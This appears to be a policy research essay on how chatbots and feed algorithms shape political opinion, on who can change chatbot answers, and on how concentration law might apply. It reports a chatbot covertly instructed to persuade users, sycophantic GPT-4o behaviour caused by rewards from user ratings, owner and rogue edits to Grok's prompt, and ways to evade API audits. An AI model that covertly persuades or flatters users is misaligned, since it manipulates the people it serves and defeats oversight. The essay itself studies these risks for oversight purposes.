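Experiments are needed to measure how much each exposure changes belief, and the amount depends on the message, the subject and the system. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Two systems with audiences of the same size could therefore differ in influence.

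Multiplication also gives the tenth exposure the same weight as the first. But repetition might make an argument less persuasive, or make it familiar and easier to accept.

### One conversation with a persuasive AI

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political. They told the AI systems to persuade by providing information.

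The human persuaders had considerable help. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Many later returned for coaching, where they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their own conversations.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side |
|---|---|
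| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | 13–14 points |

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. Under these limits it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants were poor at telling them apart.

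In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

These effects are large, but the researchers paid people to spend several minutes on a subject they might never have raised themselves. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. An experiment that assigns people a conversation measures only acceptance.

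### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues measured both steps. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups for the next eight weeks. The first group used an ordinary version. The second used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income (regular payments from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The third used the ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

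The covert version shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, and the open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts would move a person in the middle of the group to about the 51st and 64th percentiles, respectively. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey item, a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot question. On that item, the covert version moved 1% of votes and the open conversation moved 21%. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect on votes, −1.6 to 3.7 points, includes zero, but the more precise three-question index suggests a small real effect.

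The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations, and after five weeks only a third of its users had encountered the subject. The researchers then put an economic news story in everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the covert group still never saw a mention of basic income.

Low exposure explains only part of the gap. The estimated effect on people who received a persuasive mention because of the hidden instructions was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The mentions were short, with a median of 54 words on basic income compared with 212 in the open conversation.

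Timing probably matters too. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert mention could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving the message was 0.14. This estimate is less reliable, because people who discuss economics the day before a survey may differ from those who don't. But if it is roughly right, a fair comparison of the two kinds of persuasion would give a ratio closer to 3 to 1 than 10 to 1 for people who receive the message.

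The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their beliefs did not shift detectably more. The estimate is too imprecise to settle whether repetition adds anything, because its margin of error is larger than the average effect of covert persuasion.

A smaller test in the same project is closer to how a slanted answer might work in practice. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on basic income, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The main experiment also hid the chatbot's instructions,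 but in the smaller test every participant discussed the subject. The effect of a covert slant may therefore depend heavily on whether users bring up the topic.

Users of the covert version were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not send noticeably fewer messages during the eight weeks.

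### What a different feed does to attitudes

Experiments on feeds usually change what a person sees over days or months, so they estimate the combined effect of many exposures. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Their party allegiance and their hostility towards the other party did not change detectably.

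Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following in the chronological feed. This may also explain why earlier experiments that replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects. However, the 24% of participants who started on the chronological feed had opted out of X's default setting, so they may not have responded as typical users would.

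Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to change how often people saw posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms. For seven days, it moved these posts lower in some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. Participants who saw fewer felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Based on the average number of posts viewed, the first group saw roughly 107 fewer hostile posts over the week, so the effect was about a fiftieth of a degree per post. No survey could detect an effect that small from a single post, but the combined effect of many posts was measurable.

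*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. Some promoted constructive posts, and others added news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, the changes reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on news knowledge. The extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so participants could still see their usual feeds on their phones.

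| What changed | Outcome | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| One open conversation with an AI | Views on basic income | 0.36 |
| A hidden slant when users discussed the topic | Views on social media | 0.17 |
| Seven weeks of X's algorithm after a chronological feed | Policy and current events | 0.12 |
| Eight weeks of covert mentions by a chatbot | Views on basic income | 0.03 |
| Six months of alternative rankings | Hostility between parties | 0.03 |

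These figures can't show whether chatbots or feeds affect beliefs more. The X experiment changed an index covering several subjects, while the covert chatbot argued about one policy. Attitudes to basic income are also easier to change than the hostility many people have felt toward a rival party for years.

The feed experiments also changed which posts people saw, but none removed only a single dominant account, such as Elon Musk's. They show that a ranking system can influence opinion, but not how much of that influence comes from its most visible accounts.

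### Trust and checking

An answer should have more effect on someone who trusts it and doesn't check it. In the Reuters Institute survey, 20% of people said they trusted news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted most news most of the time. But trust in news from chatbots was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. A low national average is therefore a poor guide to how the people who see the answers will react.

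People may use chatbots because they trust them, or come to trust them through use, and a survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations. Trust and use are more closely related for chatbots than for social media, where people often come across news while doing something else. Velez and colleagues found a larger covert effect among users who trusted their chatbot (0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 among other users), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

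While 9% of people use chatbots for news, only 4% said they regularly click through from a chatbot to the news source. Real behaviour may differ, since people can misremember or want to sound careful. Of those who did click through from a chatbot, 51% wanted more detail, compared with 59% for search and 60% for social media. Chatbot users were more likely than the others to click to verify the news or learn about its source. A click from a chatbot may therefore be a sign of doubt, and it would be a mistake to count it as extra influence for the chatbot.

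### Wrong answers about voting

An AI system can affect a decision without persuading anyone of an opinion. A voter who gets the wrong registration deadline may lose the chance to vote. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products on questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in October were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the errors could have misled a voter, for example about the day of the election.

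The error rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the web.

A product's error rate and the size of its audience both affect how many people it misinforms. Suppose 1,000 chatbot users each ask one voting question, and they are split among products according to the worldwide user shares for May. ChatGPT's 464 users would receive about 46 wrong answers and Claude's 103 users about 34, so ChatGPT would misinform more people despite being much more accurate.

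Chatbots' error rates on election questions vary with the test. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) rated 29% of answers to general voting questions in English as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and 12% as potentially misleading. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections had at least one factual error. The tests covered different questions and products, so the figures don't show a trend.

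The effect on voters also depends on what they would have read otherwise. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false claims about three quarters of the time. One researcher told NPR that chatbots should be compared with existing search tools. If a search would have misled 10% of people and a chatbot misleads 14%, switching to the chatbot misleads an extra 4% of people.

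### A hypothetical calculation

Suppose that 10% of adults use chatbots for news and that one system has 46% of that use, with no overlap between systems. The system then reaches 4.6% of adults. If it shifts its users' opinions by an average of 1 point, the average for all adults moves by

0.10 × 0.46 × 1 = 0.046 points

or about 0.05 points. A 21-point effect would move it by 0.97, or about 1 point. The table adds a monopoly and a 5-point effect, which is close to what Gauthier and colleagues found on single questions when people switched to X's algorithm.

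| Average effect on the system's users | Population shift with 46% of use | Population shift with a monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.05 points | 0.1 points |
| 5 points | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 21 points | 1.0 points | 2.1 points |

Increasing a 46% market share to a monopoly would raise the HHI from about 3,090 to 10,000 but only slightly more than double the shift in opinion, while replacing the smallest effect in the table with the largest would multiply the shift by 21. The uncertainty about the covert effect also matters more than the market structure, because the effect's confidence interval implies a population shift between −0.07 and 0.17 points.

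The 1-point effect is an average over everyone in the covert group, including people who never saw a mention, so multiplying it by the frequency of mentions would count frequency twice. The 21-point effect applies only to people who had an openly persuasive conversation. If only one in 21 of the system's users had such a conversation, the population shift would be 0.05 points, the same as for covert persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness per exposure.

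Even 1 point is probably too high for a campaign in one direction. Velez and colleagues had the chatbot argue against whatever each participant already believed, but a company promoting a policy would gain little from users who already support it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports no sign that conversations meant to strengthen people's existing views did so. If half the users already agreed, and the rest moved by 21 points, the population shift would be about 0.5 points.

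The net shift also depends on the slant of the other systems. If they all shared the largest system's slant, the shift would be the same as under a monopoly, whatever the HHI. If the systems with the other 54% of use had an equally strong slant in the opposite direction, a 21-point effect would produce a net shift of about 0.2 points against the largest system's position.

A shift of this kind could still decide a close election, because each vote that switches sides changes the margin by two votes. Switching 1% of votes would turn a 1.5-point loss into a 0.5-point win.

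### What the experiments leave out

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. If the 21-point effect on basic income faded at the same rate as the AI's effect on attitudes, about 3 points would remain and the population shift would be 0.14 points. The timing of a conversation might therefore matter more than the number of people who have one, because a conversation the day before an election would affect the result far more than one a year before.

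Repeated conversations could slow this decline, but there is little evidence. Weekly surveys during the covert experiment showed no clear build-up over eight weeks. But most of those users saw only a few short mentions, so the surveys are weak evidence about people who discuss politics with a chatbot every day.

There is even less evidence about personal decisions. The donation experiment measured real behaviour, but with a £1 bonus and a cause that few people oppose. People who ask a chatbot whether to see a doctor or leave a job have chosen the subject and may act on the reply within hours. This could make the effect per answer much larger than in the political experiments, where the chatbot argued against what people already believed. But people may take more care over decisions with serious consequences. Researchers could measure the effect by varying a chatbot's advice on safe choices,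 such as which of two equally good courses to take, and recording what people do.

The experiments also account only partly for the influence of other sources. Participants in the covert experiment continued to read news and talk to friends for eight weeks, so the 1-point effect reflects some of that influence. The 21-point effect comes from a survey taken straight after the conversation, before participants could hear from anyone else. A more realistic test would let people discuss the subject with friends or consult a second chatbot before answering, and would record what they would have read if they hadn't used the first one.

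## Accounting for who can change the answers

Market share measures how many people use an AI system, and experiments can estimate how much its answers affect them. Neither shows who can change those answers, how quickly, or whether anyone outside the company would notice.

### Writing, ranking and answering

On a social platform, users write the posts and the platform ranks them. The owner can gain from the ranking, as Musk did when X's algorithm roughly doubled his reach, but the software still has to choose among posts that other people wrote.

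An AI developer holds both powers and has at least four ways to change what people read.

1. Training adjusts the model itself, so it affects every product that uses the new version.
2. Standing instructions, known as the system prompt, are text that the company adds to each conversation before the user's question. Changing them takes no new training.
3. Retrieval determines what the system reads before it answers. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes how Grok, when a user asked what it thought about a controversial subject, would search X for Musk's position. xAI corrected this by editing the system prompt.
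4. Product settings control matters such as how long the model reasons before replying.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet argue in *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) that rules borrowed from social media treat AI output like users' posts. Such rules protect individual rights but are poorly suited to addressing effects on public knowledge as a whole.

### An unauthorised edit to Grok

X users can tag Grok in a public conversation and get a public reply. On 14 May 2025, many of these replies discussed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever the question. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites a user who asked about a baseball player's salary. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes another baseball question, from a podcast's account.

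xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining the episode late on Thursday, and it did not name the person responsible. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the change had bypassed xAI's review process and that xAI had reversed it. The company promised extra checks, a round-the-clock monitoring team and public system prompts.

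Users noticed quickly because the replies were public and absurdly off topic. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer. X users also found an earlier, less conspicuous edit from February, which briefly stopped Grok from using sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.

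### Changes that the owner wanted

Musk has also openly changed Grok's answers. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns (WUSF, 2025).

*The New York Times* tested whether such changes had a wider effect. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok and recreated its older versions by applying the system prompts xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Answers to about a third had moved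 to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

Matthews took Grok's disagreement with X's conservative users as a sign that models converge no matter who owns them. The newspaper's test supports a weaker version of this claim, since Musk's company could shift many answers within weeks, but not all of them in the direction he wanted.

### A flattering version of ChatGPT

OpenAI's best-known incident began with training. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company gave ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o that flattered them, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined badly. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. This weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which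 had limited flattery.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests before its release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back before paying users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

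The update therefore lasted four or five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Some of them would not have opened it in those days or would have used another model, but even a fifth of them would have been 100 million people.

Complaints are an unreliable way to detect this kind of fault, because many people enjoy being agreed with. If the update had been a little less flattering, user ratings might have counted in its favour for months.

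### Slower discoveries in 2026

Another case shows how long a subtle change can last. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to an optional "Nerdy" personality. While training the model for that personality, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Its responses therefore used the word about 78 times as often as other responses did.

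The habit spread beyond that personality. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions as in responses with them. OpenAI had also reused some of the model's own responses as training examples, which could reinforce the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but by then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins even more often.

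Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count. A slight preference for one side of a policy debate could spread the same way, and nobody could find it by searching for a single word. OpenAI also took months to explain the goblin habit even though it had caused it, which shows that a company can change its models' answers without understanding the change.

Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code, its programming tool. Customers complained about its quality for six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three separate changes. At first, the company had trouble telling these complaints from ordinary grumbling, and its own tests did not reproduce the faults.

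| Change | How the company made it | Reached users | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | Training | 24–25 April 2025 | 28–29 April 2025 |
| Grok's replies about South Africa | System prompt | 14 May 2025 | Within hours |
| ChatGPT's goblins | Training | By November 2025 | Partly, from March 2026 |
| Less reasoning in Claude Code | Product setting | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | Software bug | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 |
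| Shorter replies in Claude Code | System prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 |

These are all changes that somebody discovered, so they probably make detection look faster than it is.

### Three figures to put beside each share

None of these changes would have altered the HHI. Two markets with the chatbot shares of May 2026 would both have an HHI of about 3,090, even if their rules for changing a chatbot differed. Suppose the leading developer in the first market can send an unannounced change to all its users in a day, while in the second it must announce each change and try it on 1% of its users for two weeks as outsiders test it. A harmful change would reach 46% of chatbot users in the first market before outsiders could examine it, and about 0.5% in the second.

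Expected agreement has the same limitation. It stays the same if a system gives all its users one answer on Monday and a different one on Tuesday, because the users agree with each other as much as before.

Analysts could therefore record three more figures for each system.

1. The number of people one change reaches. This depends on how the company makes the change. The edit to Grok's prompt affected the bot on X, whereas a newly trained model can affect several products, including other companies'. Apple's new Siri uses models based on Gemini, and Musk has said that Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, according to Constantin (2026), in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*.
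2. The time outsiders would need to detect a change. Auditors could estimate this from past incidents or from trials in which a company makes a harmless change without telling them when.
3. The ease of switching. Surveys could ask how many users already have a second system, and how many of those systems run on a different model.

The first two figures give a rough measure of exposure:

user-days = users reached × days before reversal

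Among 100 people who each use one chatbot system daily, a 5-day fault in a system with 46 users causes 230 user-days of exposure. A fault that lasts 34 days, as the first Claude Code change did, causes 340 user-days in a system with only 10 users. The smaller system does more harm in this example because its fault takes longer to correct.

### How soon could outsiders notice?

Outsiders can cheaply detect that a model has changed. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses where software sends requests to a model. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. A sudden shift in the average probabilities suggested a change. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at one OpenAI model's prices.

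Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes. They asked some of the companies about earlier changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details.

That method needs the model's probabilities, which most endpoints don't provide. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, works without them by using prompts for which two possible first words are almost tied. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, so answers that used to start with either word now start with only one. The researchers found 8 lasting changes at 53 endpoints in 23 days. One host confirmed in its public change log that it had replaced a model with an entirely different one.

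But neither method shows what changed or whether it matters. Both also test the service sold to programmers, which may differ from the chatbot that the public uses. Anthropic's three changes did not affect the service for programmers, so neither method would have detected them.

To detect a political slant, an auditor has to ask the chatbot political questions before and after the change. Suppose a developer raises the proportion of answers that favour some policy from 50% to 90%. By a standard calculation, the auditor would need about 20 answers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. If the proportion rises only to 60%, the auditor would need about 390 from each. That is still feasible if the auditor asked about that policy before the change. Users are less likely to notice a subtle slant, and even the covert persuasion that Velez and colleagues tested made them only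 slightly more suspicious.

### What limits a developer's control

Published rules make some changes easier to recognise as faults. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery when the company released the GPT-4o update. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, could therefore tell Fortune (2025) that the model had goals other than those OpenAI wanted. The Model Spec did not prevent the release, because OpenAI had not written a test for that rule.

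Published system prompts are more specific. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that Anthropic and xAI published theirs, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers did not. The prompts for ChatGPT and Gemini, which together had 74% of chatbot users in May 2026, were therefore not public. The institute also quotes the European Union's code of practice, under which signatories report each model's system prompt and a specification of its intended behaviour.

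Publishing prompts helps only if the published text is complete. Anthropic's published prompts left out the descriptions of Claude's tools. xAI blamed a burst of antisemitic replies in July 2025 partly on a line in Grok's prompt, but Willison, a programmer who follows these disclosures, could not find that line in the published history. He suggested that xAI automatically update its public copy whenever it deploys a new prompt, because manual updates were not working.

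Bad publicity can also hurt an AI company. After the July replies, Turkey blocked some access to Grok and Poland planned to complain to the European Commission, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). But by Apptopia's figures, Grok's share of app use grew more than ninefold in the year to January 2026, despite three scandals. The scandals did not drive most users away, though Grok's share might have grown faster without them.

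Users can leave only if they know about a change and are willing to go. Many could switch easily, since one in five users of AI apps already has more than one. Others may be attached to one system. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some people grieve when a company updates their AI companion's personality. These users would probably notice a change quickly but might be slow to leave.

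Open-weight models limit the developer more firmly, because it can't recall or alter the copies people have downloaded. Whoever runs a copy also chooses the system prompt, according to an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's indicator. Auditors can compare a saved copy with the version a company serves. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes such a test, but warns that a dishonest company could recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

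However, most people would use an open-weight model through a company that hosts it, and that company can change it. In the first of the two monitoring studies, 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models. OpenAI's and xAI's own endpoints had about 0.1 suspected changes a year each, compared with about 1.1 for those of the other eight companies, most of which host other developers' models. An open-weight model protects people from later changes by its developer, but only people who run their own copy avoid changes by a host too.

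## Judging whether a concentration figure signals harm

A company that can change a chatbot's answers has more influence if half the public uses that chatbot than if hardly anyone does. High concentration is therefore a reasonable concern. Competition and media law already treat some concentration figures as signs of harm, though a threshold written for one kind of harm may be a poor guide to another.

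### Thresholds in merger and media law

The best-known threshold comes from American merger policy. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* (2023) defines a market with an HHI above 1,800 as "highly concentrated". The authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves either the market's HHI above 1,800 or the merged firm with more than 30% of the market. The companies can rebut the presumption, but they need stronger evidence the further the figures exceed the thresholds. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has since confirmed that the guideline remains in effect.

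Chatbots had an HHI by users of about 3,090 in May 2026, well above the first threshold of 1,800. An HHI of 3,090 is equivalent to 3.2 equal-sized systems, and 1,800 is equivalent to 5.6. ChatGPT had 46.4% of users, so buying a rival with more than about 1.1% would trigger the presumption. A merger of Gemini and Claude would add 571 points to the HHI. Two chatbots with 3.9% each could merge without triggering the presumption, because that would add only 30 points.

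The guideline covers anything that firms trade, so it would apply to a merger of chatbot companies, but it has no separate threshold for AI or the media. It also doesn't apply to a company that grows by attracting users, so if ChatGPT's share rose from 46% to 81% without an acquisition, only other parts of antitrust law could apply.

The threshold concerns the risk that a merger removes a competitor or makes it easier for the remaining firms to coordinate. It dates from guidelines issued in 1982, and the authorities raised it in 2010 and restored it in 2023. The 30% figure comes from a 1963 Supreme Court decision on a bank merger, in which the court declined to say where undue concentration begins but was sure that 30% was enough. None of this reasoning is about what customers believe. Fierce competition on price and features wouldn't prevent two chatbots from giving people the same false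 answer, and a monopoly's answers could be accurate even if it charged high prices.

The threshold would also flag many news markets. In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, Carragher and Carley found a median of 4.5 effective owners across 77 countries, which corresponds to an HHI of about 2,200. Among the 42 countries with the best ownership data, the median HHI was 1,715, just below the threshold.

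Germany's state media treaty, the Medienstaatsvertrag (MStV), lets a company run any number of national television channels unless this gives it dominant power over opinion. Under *§ 60 Sicherung der Meinungsvielfalt im Fernsehen* ("safeguarding diversity of opinion in television"), the law presumes such power when a company's channels average 30% of the audience over a year, or 25% if the company also dominates a related media market. A broadcaster can reach the limit without a merger, just by being popular.

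If Germany applied these limits to shares of chatbot users, ChatGPT would exceed the higher limit. Gemini, with 27.7%, would exceed the lower one, which would matter if Google's position in search counted as dominance of a related market. But a share of chatbot use is very different from a share of everything people watch or read. ChatGPT's attention share for news is at most about 10%, a third of the higher limit.

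The German rule covers only television, and the people who apply it consider this a problem. In *Social Media, KI & Co*, Gounalakis, the chair of Germany's commission on media concentration (KEK), writes that threats to diversity of opinion have long extended beyond scheduled television. According to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the central finding of the commission's latest report is that the treaty no longer suits a market in which audiences are moving to very large platforms that use algorithms and AI to deliver content.

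According to Die Medienanstalten (2026), the joint organisation of Germany's media authorities, the European Media Freedom Act requires scrutiny of media mergers in general, whereas the German treaty covers only those in private broadcasting. The organisation recommends that the German states adopt a cross-media rule, despite doubts about whether the EU has the power to require one. The Rundfunkkommission der Länder's *Diskussionsentwurf* (2025), a draft reform of the treaty, had postponed this change. Even a cross-media merger rule would not cover a chatbot that became dominant without a merger.

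Carragher and Carley argue that licence caps and merger reviews are national rules aimed at owners, while an AI system's choice of sources affects many countries at once. They write that no media regulator holds AI systems accountable for these choices, and they want antitrust rules to cover them. Whether such rules would help depends on what harm concentration causes.

### Fewer chances to compare sources

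Gutoreva and colleagues call one possible harm "epistemic centralization". People who read a single answer instead of a list of search results lose the chance to compare sources. They may feel they understand the subject, because an explanation is always available, but they can't check what the system left out. Research on older automation found that people accept confident recommendations too readily and check less themselves, especially under time pressure.

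This loss occurs within each answer, however concentrated the market is. If ten equally popular chatbots each gave one answer without sources, the HHI would be only 1,000, but none of their users could compare sources. A market with a single chatbot would have an HHI of 10,000, yet users could still compare sources if the chatbot displayed several that conflicted. Accordingly, the remedies Gutoreva and colleagues propose are changes to the product, such as showing where claims come from, stating uncertainty and prompting users to verify high-stakes answers.

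Their argument is theoretical, and they acknowledge that nobody has directly tested their framework. The size of the loss also depends on what people did before. It is smaller for someone who always clicked on the first search result and so made little use of the other nine.

Peter and colleagues worry about the longer-term effects of similar answers, not the similarity itself. They think AI could become so much easier to use than the alternatives that people stop encountering views outside the narrow range it offers. The subjects that remain prominent would then influence which issues the public cares about and politicians take up. A falling HHI would be little protection against this if the systems were becoming more alike.

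### Errors that many people share

A second opinion is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, consider people who apply to several lenders or employers whose models learned from the same data. Suppose that each of three models has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular applicant. All three reject the applicant 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if their errors always coincide, in which case applying to all three gives the applicant no better chance than applying to one.

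Training a model again may correct errors that come from randomness in the training process, but retraining on the same data can't correct errors that come from gaps in the data. For example, if one person in 1,000 has a rare characteristic and the training data describe 1,000 random people, there is a 37% chance that none of them has it. In that case, every model trained on those data lacks evidence about such people. Reducing the chance to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data. Chatbots could have the same problem with a rare disease, and launching more chatbots trained on the same text would lower the HHI without helping patients who have it.

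*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes the best-known model of shared algorithms, which Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan set out in 2021. Two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own private algorithm or with a more accurate public one. In some cases, each firm does better with the public algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet the two people they hire would be better on average if both used their private algorithms. The private algorithms make independent mistakes, so together they contain more information than the public one.

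Something similar could happen in a referendum where voters accept their chosen source's answer about which option is better. Suppose one source is right 85% of the time, and three others are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another. An individual voter is most likely to be right by choosing the first source. But if the electorate divided equally among the other three, the majority would be right whenever at least two of those sources were, which is 89.6% of the time. If the three always made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 80% of the time, and it would be better for everyone to use the first source. Competition therefore improves this kind of collective decision only if the competitors' errors are independent enough. The wrong answers that rival models share on exams suggest that chatbots' errors are far from independent.

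### One place from which to influence everybody

A dominant system gives its owner, a government or an intruder one place from which to influence a large part of the public. The unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt, for example, would have affected more people if Grok had been more popular.

Concentration doesn't necessarily increase the average harm from capture, though. Suppose each system has a 1% chance of capture in a given year. With a monopoly, somebody has a 1% chance of gaining control of everyone's answers. With ten equal-sized systems, the chance that somebody captures at least one is 9.6%, but each capture affects only a tenth of users. In both cases, capture affects an average of 1% of users per year.

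The monopoly is worse if the harm grows faster than the number of people affected. Misleading a tenth of voters might not change an election, while misleading all of them would. A monopoly is also a more attractive target, although its owner may be able to afford better security.

Some evidence suggests that owners of news organisations interfere more in concentrated markets. Carragher and Carley compared their concentration figures for 55 countries with a survey in which journalists rated how much influence owners had on their work. Owner influence had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the HHI and 0.36 with the largest owner's share, and the association with the HHI persisted after allowing for GDP per person, internet access and population. These correlations are modest and don't show that concentration causes interference. For example, a government that puts pressure on journalists may also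 help friendly owners buy more outlets.

### Which objections to shared algorithms survive

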